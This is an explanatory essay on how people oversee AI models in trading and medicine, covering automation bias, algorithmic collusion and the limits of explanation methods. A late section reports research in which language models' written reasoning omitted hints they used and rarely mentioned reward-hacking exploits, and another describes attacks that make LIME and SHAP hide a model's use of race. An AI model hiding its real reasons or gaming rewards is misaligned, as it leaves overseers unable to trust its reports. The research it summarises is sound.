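A model that is harmless when one firm uses it can cause trouble when many firms use similar ones. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell one unit of a share. If they decide independently, buying and selling mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance is 10 units. If the correlation between any two firms' decisions is only 0.1, the typical imbalance grows to about 33 units, and if they all act alike it is 100. Larger imbalances move prices more. Each model's decision to sell could be sound, and each model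 could pass every test its firm ran, because the danger comes from many firms trading the same way at once.

The strongest reason to worry about trading firms acting alike is that they buy models from the same few suppliers, so a fault in one supplier's model could affect many firms at once. But firms have reasons to trade differently, since a strategy that everyone uses soon stops being profitable. They also hold different investments and can give the same purchased model different data and instructions. And such behavior isn't new, since human traders followed one another into crashes long before machine learning.

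Learning programs may also come to cooperate against other traders. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs have private information about what an asset is worth. Each program tries orders of different sizes and gradually favours those that have made money. The programs often learned to trade cautiously and kept higher profits than they would have under competition, which should push them to trade aggressively until most of the profit disappears. They did this without communicating or being instructed to collude.

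The programs came to trade cautiously in two ways. When prices were fairly calm, a sudden price move could reveal that one program had traded aggressively. The others would then trade aggressively for a while, which made the first program's aggression unprofitable, so restraint earned more. When prices were noisy, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose cautious trading always earns 1, while aggressive trading earns 6 or loses 2 with equal probability, an average of 2. A program that tries aggressive trading and loses twice may give it up and never learn that it earns more on average. A program that wins early will keep trading aggressively and correct its estimate. Mistakes in favour of caution therefore last longer, and programs that learn in the same way tend to make the same ones.

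Either way, a regulator who examined why one of these programs traded as it did would correctly find that large orders had lost money. The harm would appear only in the market as a whole, where prices would be less informative and other traders would pay more.

The simulation is evidence that this can happen, but not that it does happen in real markets. The programs learn over a very long run in a market whose rules never change, while real markets change constantly. In a real market, competitors who noticed the high profits could also enter, and firms do not all use the same simple learning method. The largest firms, such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not yet let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that relays a Financial Times report.

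### How well do firms understand their own models?

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Firms mostly attributed their partial understanding to models bought from other companies. The question covered every use of AI, and firms rated 62% of their uses as having little impact on the business, so partial understanding was not always dangerous. The firms were also assessing themselves, so the 34% figure may be too high. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, but a firm can calculate Shapley values for a model and still not know why it works.

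The same two bodies published a new survey in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions had changed, and that most detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered in full. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

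Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, and 24% did for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, and for those systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. IT-Online's survey suggests that many banks would accept even less transparency for a better result, since 63% of the leaders said they would use a black box if it outperformed a model they could explain. That hypothetical choice assumed the better performance was real, but an overfitted backtest makes a model look better than it is.

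## Do people notice when a model's advice is wrong?

Hospitals, police forces and lenders often count on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well this works in medicine by giving doctors and nurses advice that the researchers knew was wrong. The doctors and nurses caught some of it, but in several experiments they followed about half. In one of these, they did so even though they said they trusted the wrong advice less than the right advice.

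### Following the model and missing what it missed

People make errors of commission when they follow a model's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the model did not flag it. Errors of commission include removing a harmless mole because ink around it raised a skin cancer device's score, and arresting someone based on a false face match. A radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a collapsed lung because the network gave a low score to a patient without a chest drain.

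van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines errors of commission more strictly, as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The stricter definition is useful for deciding whether someone showed automation bias. A doctor who ignored a contradictory test result did, but a doctor with nothing else to go on may simply have had bad information.

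Errors of omission are probably harder to catch than false alarms. A false alarm points to something a person can check, such as a spot on a mammogram. When the model flags nothing, the person has to search the whole image. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 primary care cases, and PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that about three-quarters of their severely harmful errors were omissions. That figure doesn't measure how often doctors failed to notice the omissions.

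*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that in small reading experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion and when it missed a cancer. The review also covers MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice of reading each one twice. Its results are more reassuring. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers, more women should have received a cancer diagnosis between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers that the AI missed, but any such losses did not outweigh the cancers it helped them find.

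### How often people accept wrong advice

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians short descriptions of 21 invented patients, each with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. They judged about 66% of the recommendations correctly, compared with the 52% they would have scored by rejecting all of them.

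Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They seem to have had some sense of which recommendations were bad, but often accepted them anyway. The result may not apply in hospitals, because most participants were nurses judging diagnoses, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, which no real product would be.

A hard case can mislead both a person and a model, so a shared wrong answer does not prove that the model caused the person's mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched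 its error in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestions and in 38.8% if they could not.

Most of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points are the best estimate of what the wrong suggestions added, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The assistant also helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the team deliberately chose difficult cases. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment never judged the same cases without advice, so nobody knows how many of the wrong diagnoses they would have reached alone.

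### Specialists who had already given an answer

Another way to isolate the model's effect is to ask people for an answer before they see its advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with a real AI model's estimates on the screen.

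The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one common method of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above this level, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that agreed with the AI. In 29 others, the expert's first answer was wrong and they changed it to agree with the AI's correct one.

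The experts rarely adopted the AI's estimate outright. Their second estimates landed roughly halfway between their first estimates and the AI's, with slightly more weight on their own. Suppose a sample has 20% tumor cells, and the expert first says 20% but the AI says 40%. A second estimate of about 29% looks like a modest compromise, but it puts the sample on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Averaging is often a good way to use advice, since the errors in two independent estimates tend to partly cancel. When the experts had unlimited time, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But they still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less than when it was good.

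The 7% could understate or overstate how often wrong advice misled people. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But people who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks will sometimes change their answer without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier studies in other medical fields found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

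### Warned doctors and real clinics

Training in how AI fails does not seem to be enough to stop doctors from being misled by it. In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added serious mistakes and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial took place in Pakistan in 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

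Both groups had access to AI, so the trial does not show how the misled physicians would have done without it. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group.

All of these experiments used invented or simulated patients, or stored images, so a careless participant could not harm anyone. Doctors may take more care when a patient is in the room. In practice, they can also ask questions, order tests and talk to colleagues. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on doctors' responses to advice, lists among its limitations that it involved no risk and no such conversations.

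*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined nearly 1,500 responses that an AI tool gave to clinicians during real consultations in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 115 (7.8%) included potentially harmful recommendations. The clinicians appeared to follow this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48.

So clinicians at least partly followed harmful advice in 58% of the cases where they received it, which is no better than we would expect from the invented cases. Because the tool was usually right, they fully adopted harmful advice in fewer than 2 of every 100 consultations. The evaluators had to infer from records what each clinician had done, and they rated only 37 of the 115 responses as major safety concerns. Clinicians might also have made some of the same decisions without the tool.

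### The cost of checking

Most doctors do not expect to defer to an AI they disagree with. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents agreed that a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. They may be right, but the question only covers disagreements that doctors notice, and a doctor who sees the model's answer before forming an opinion may never notice one.

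Forming an independent opinion takes work. The pathology experts could have counted the cells in each image, which is more accurate than estimating by eye but too slow for routine use. So they checked the AI against their own rough estimates, which gave them little reason to reject an AI estimate that was 15 points away.

Even a careful check of a model's advice can be unreliable. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians chose treatments for complex cases of sepsis. Most cases came with imperfect AI advice, but each physician also had one case without any. In those cases, they chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who miss the best treatment in more than half of such cases cannot easily tell which of the AI's recommendations to refuse.

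Time pressure may make experts rely more on a model's advice. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images, and the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates on those images. The AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but their average error in these cases was larger with it (28 percentage points against 19). With only 19 cases on each side, the difference in error size could be chance. The study is also a weak guide to a busy hospital, where the pressure comes from a long queue of cases rather than a countdown.

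### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A good model creates a different problem. Suppose a doctor and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The doctor is right 90% of the time, and the model's mistakes are independent of the doctor's.

| Model's accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 (69%) |
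| 90% | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 98% | 116 | 18 (16%) |

With the 98% model, a doctor who always follows their own opinion will make 100 mistakes, while one who always accepts the model's answer will make the model's 20 mistakes. To do better than the model, the doctor would need some way to tell the 18 disagreements where the model is wrong from the 98 where the doctor is wrong.

Doctors may defer to a model because they rely on an accuracy figure that no longer applies, not because they are lazy or gullible. If a model reached 98% accuracy by using a shortcut and is right only 80% of the time at a new hospital, the doctor should be right in most disagreements there. But a doctor who has learned to attribute disagreements to their own mistakes will keep deferring to the model.

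Choudhury and colleagues argue that a system's good past performance can gradually raise people's trust until they stop examining its output closely. Their own experiment could not test this because the AI was wrong so often. Experimenters generally include many wrong answers because a study with one error in every hundred cases would need a very large number of participants. It is therefore hard to say how people behave with a model that almost never fails, which is the kind hospitals would most like to buy.

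### Does experience help?

Experience seems to give some protection. In the pathology study, experts with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.51, and each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a drop of about 0.06. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted answer doesn't show that the doctor has checked it.

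Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive different kinds of AI explanation or none. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Using a model could also erode the skill needed to check it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterward. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

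### Learning from what happens to patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover a faulty model by watching what happens to their patients, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

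The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
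|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians treated according to the labels, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. The 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it as more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more than the rest.

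In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so at the rates in the table, about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. Past treatment similarly made the 1990s pneumonia models wrong about asthma.

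With the useless drug, the two groups recovered equally often, but each physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. That left about seven untreated patients in the group from whom the physician could learn that people recovered just as often without the drug. A physician who remembered only the treated patients would recall about 16 recoveries and think the drug had worked.

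Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, that treating by the labels may have been sensible at the start. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease and weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI. Their final ratings are harder to defend, since by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public gave the same result, so medical training did not seem to help. The setting was artificial, however, and a real doctor would know much more about each patient.

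Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they lost points for accepting its mistakes. Even so, their trust in it fell by only about half a point out of seven over the 21 cases, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases. In practice, doctors usually get worse feedback than this, and they may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home.

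### A right answer gives no warning

In nearly all of these experiments, the model gave a wrong answer, so an attentive person had a chance of noticing. When a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, there is no error in the answer to notice. If a device rates a melanoma as dangerous because of the ink around it, a dermatologist who also recognizes the melanoma will agree, and neither the biopsy nor any later outcome will show a mistake. Each agreement gives the dermatologist another reason to trust the device, including when it flags a harmless mole with ink around it.

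Even someone who rejects a wrong answer may not realise that the model has a deeper fault. A 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, provides some evidence of this. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, an opinion piece by the physician Hudes, reports that researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when they had not. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

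Physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, so their judgement protected some patients. But almost none recognised that someone had tampered with the advice, so they had no particular reason to distrust the next recommendation or warn a colleague. Similarly, a radiologist can correct a network's mistake on a patient without a chest drain and never learn that the network depends on drains.

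A direct test would first show people cases in which the model is right because of a shortcut, then cases in which the shortcut fails. Researchers could measure whether people became wary before the first wrong answer. It is hard to see how people could become wary that early without some information about what the model's output depends on.

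## Do explanations help people catch wrong reasons?

A radiologist cannot tell from a correct diagnosis that the network relied on a chest drain. Post hoc explanations could show what the output depended on. In most experiments, though, people who received explanations still accepted wrong answers or failed to recognise a faulty model. Explanations helped most clearly in tasks where they made the answer itself easy to check.

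### How the common methods work

Software can make a heat map, or saliency map, by covering each patch of an image in turn and recording how much the output changes. Gradient methods instead calculate how much the output would change if each pixel, or each value inside the network, changed slightly. The most common gradient method in medicine is Grad-CAM, which appeared in 20 of the 51 studies that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because it uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each value summarises a large patch of the image. A heat map shows which areas affected the output but not which features in them mattered. If it highlights a lung, the network may have responded to an infection or to the scanner's contrast setting.

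To explain a black box's decision about one case, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Adebayo and colleagues mention a well-known use of LIME, which revealed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. As an invented example, suppose such a network gives a photograph a 92% probability of showing a wolf, which falls to 30% with the snow hidden, 88% with the animal hidden and 26% with both hidden. The formula 26 + 62 × (snow visible) + 4 × (animal visible), where each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, fits all four results, so LIME would rate the snow as far more important than the animal. With dozens of patches, the formula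 only approximates the network's output, and it also depends on how the software hides each patch.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates Shapley values, which lenders also use to share out a prediction among an applicant's inputs. The credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in that average when input i is also known, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

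With two inputs there are only two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half. For example, in the invented hospital with the marked X-rays, where half the patients were ill, a patient's X-ray might have both the meaningless mark and the true clinical sign.

| What is known about the patient | Average predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The mark | 95% |
| The clinical sign | 80% |
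| Both | 98.7% |

The mark's credit is ½ × (95 − 50) + ½ × (98.7 − 80), or about 32 points. The sign's credit is ½ × (80 − 50) + ½ × (98.7 − 95), or about 17 points. These add up to the full rise from 50% to 98.7%. The version of SHAP that treats the inputs as independent would give the mark 41 points and the sign 8.

Either result would alert a developer, but only because this model has an input called "mark". An image model's inputs are just pixels, so SHAP can attribute a prediction to a region, but a person must work out what in that region mattered. The number of sets also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

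### Doctors and a model that guessed from age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in a randomised trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

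The clinicians judged two patients without AI, then six with a model's estimates. The estimates came from a reasonably accurate model for three of those six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which comes with age.

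Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Estimates only | Estimates with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit, but it gives little reason to expect one.

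To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician had to know that the colors marked what the model used, realize that the bones were a clue to age, and then discard the estimate and make the diagnosis alone. Jabbour suggested that clinicians may struggle to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. The clinicians in the study also saw only a few patients, and would have more chances to notice a pattern if their hospital used one model for months. On the other hand, a map that highlights bones in a pneumonia case is unusually suspicious, and many real shortcuts would be harder to see.

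### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing patients, so they had little time to investigate the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on an easier task, helping someone decide whether a model was fit to use. They planted a hospital tag in the hand X-rays mentioned earlier, and also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Their other models graded knee X-rays and identified dog breeds. Because they had planted the cues, they knew which models were faulty.

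The study tested several kinds of heat map and two other methods. Concept activation measures how much a feature chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", influences the output. Training point ranking lists the training images that most affected a particular output.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag if a tester already suspected it and used an image that contained it. On images without the tag, a faulty model's heat maps had no tag to highlight and so gave no clear warning. A doctor checking a faulty network that detects drains would face the same problem with a patient who had no drain. The heat maps also gave false alarms, because they highlighted the tag to some extent even when the model did not rely on it. Neither heat maps nor concept activation reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to test for it.

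The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants got a warning about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
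|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't work when people don't know what to look for. In their table, though, heat maps and concept activation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 even without a warning. A 3 is a neutral rating, so a hospital might still buy the model.

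Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain more information than people manage to extract. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. A score of 50% would mean the explanations contained no usable information.

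On pictures of simple shapes with a small square added in the corner as a cue, the classifier was right 80% of the time when given heat maps and 89% when given lists of influential training images. When the cue was random noise, the figures were 72% and 80%. The hardest images neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it pointed to. On these, accuracy was between 59% and 69% with heat maps and between 71% and 86% with the training images.

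This is a fair reply to the claim that explanations contain no evidence of an unknown cue, but it is of limited help to a hospital. The classifier learned from 140 models whose faults the researchers already knew, while a hospital typically has one model and doesn't know its faults. A classifier trained to detect reliance on a square may also fail to detect reliance on a chest drain. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see the differences, and that researchers need new tools to make use of them.

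### Confidence rises more easily than accuracy

Clinicians tend to like explanations. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it, and 20 of 22 studies found that clinicians considered them useful. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the mistakes, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

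One of the two successes presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed clinicians similar past cases. Neither used ordinary heat maps. They involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, so these approaches are promising but not yet proven. In one of the failures, clinicians still went along with the model 86% of the time when it was wrong.

Some of the larger studies separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance, and 31% of the changes the heat maps prompted were mistakes. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a COVID-19 model with heat maps on real patients and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, more detailed explanations of breast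 cancer predictions made 28 clinicians less accurate.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, partly because the median study had only 10 clinicians. The favorable results deserve more doubt than the unfavorable ones, because doctors in a small study can easily say they like a heat map when asked. In one study, 27 eye specialists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

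A study can also make explanations look helpful by testing only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this and lists it among its limitations. When the advice is always right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation irrelevant to the case.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested that possibility by giving doctors deliberately faulty explanations. Eight doctors first chose insulin doses for 40 patient records. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw a model's dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The added improvement with the explanation could be due to chance. The doctors'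 confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 alone to 7.8 with the dose and 8.5 with the explanation.

For 10 more cases, the researchers kept the model's advice but shuffled its explanation without the doctors' knowledge, so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for less experienced doctors.

This suggests that the content of an explanation affects how doctors respond to it, which is mildly encouraging. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who rightly became less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation would lower the score. With eight doctors and 10 cases, the test is also too small to estimate how often a bad explanation leads to a bad dose.

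### Explanations that hide the reason

The person who supplies an explanation may not want others to see what the model uses. LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on altered copies of a case, and the copies often combine facts that never occur together, such as an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that decides by race for realistic applicants but switches to a harmless rule based on income for the strange combinations. The explanation would come mostly from the strange combinations, so it would show income as the reason, even though the model used race for every real applicant.

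Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, showed that misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a black box. An explanation can also name the wrong input without any attack, as in Rudin's example of the arrest model that seemed to use race.

Well-intentioned changes to explanations can also make wrong reasons harder to catch. He et al. found that their early explanations sometimes clashed with medical knowledge, so they worked with specialists to constrain them. One constraint kept the explanations from overemphasizing missing records. Afterwards, the explanations' top ten factors included 80.6% of those the experts considered most important, up from 58.6%.

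The researchers constrained only the explanation and left the model that chose the dose unchanged. If the early explanations were bad approximations of the model, the constraints improved them. But if the model did rely on missing records, which is a plausible shortcut in hospital data, the constraints would have hidden the fault without fixing it. Agreement with experts does not show which happened. To find out, the researchers would need to change the records and see whether the dose changed.

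### When a language model writes its own explanation

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heat map. However, the model generates these reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the process that produced the answer. For example, a model could describe a shadow on a lung without having used the scan to reach its answer.

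Researchers can test such accounts by planting a cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. In such cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

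The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted flaw let them score well without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Similarly, a network that had learned to detect chest drains might explain its answers by describing the lung.

Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. The hints were also simple enough to use without much reasoning, and a model that needs many steps to reach an answer may have to write more of those steps down. Written reasoning can still be useful when it mentions a bad reason, but if it doesn't mention a shortcut, a doctor can't take that as evidence that the model didn't use one.

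### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Explanations have worked better in a less realistic setting. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people tried to pick the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. It explained its choice by highlighting a path to the exit, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

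In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. People could solve a small maze almost as easily as they could follow the path. In large mazes, which were hard to solve, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path. A written version of the same path ("left, left, up") was no better than no explanation, probably because it took so much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried that version.

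Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. Suppose a model is wrong with probability p, a person loses L by accepting a wrong answer, and a check that always finds the error takes effort worth c. Checking is worthwhile only if p × L is greater than c. In one of their experiments, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Since the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, participants who accepted every answer would have lost an average of at least 10 cents a maze at the higher rate but a fraction of a cent at the lower one.

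The same calculation explains why a better model may get less scrutiny. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, p falls from 20% to 2%, and checking is as worthwhile as before only if it takes a tenth of the effort or the stakes are ten times higher. In medicine the stakes are high, but the doctor does the checking and the patient bears most of the loss from a mistake.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research by whether the explanation did this. In the five where it did, including the maze experiments, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The failures include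 studies of pretrial detention, lending, re-offending and sepsis treatment.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and all five successes involved puzzles or questions whose answers people could look up or reason out. The theory has not had an equally clear success in a hospital, but it suggests where to look for one. If a model reports a fracture and marks its position, a radiologist can check that spot, although this doesn't help with fractures the model misses. When a model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again, no explanation lets anyone check the prediction on the day of the hearing.

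Checking also takes knowledge that the explanation can't supply. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue this formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. An explanation is calculated from the model, so it can show a person how the model behaves, but someone with no knowledge of the task cannot tell from it where the model is wrong. Only a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous would have questioned the asthma rule. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to accept a prediction when the explanation matched their intuitions. That helps when the intuitions are sound, but it also makes people more likely to accept a shortcut that looks medically sensible.

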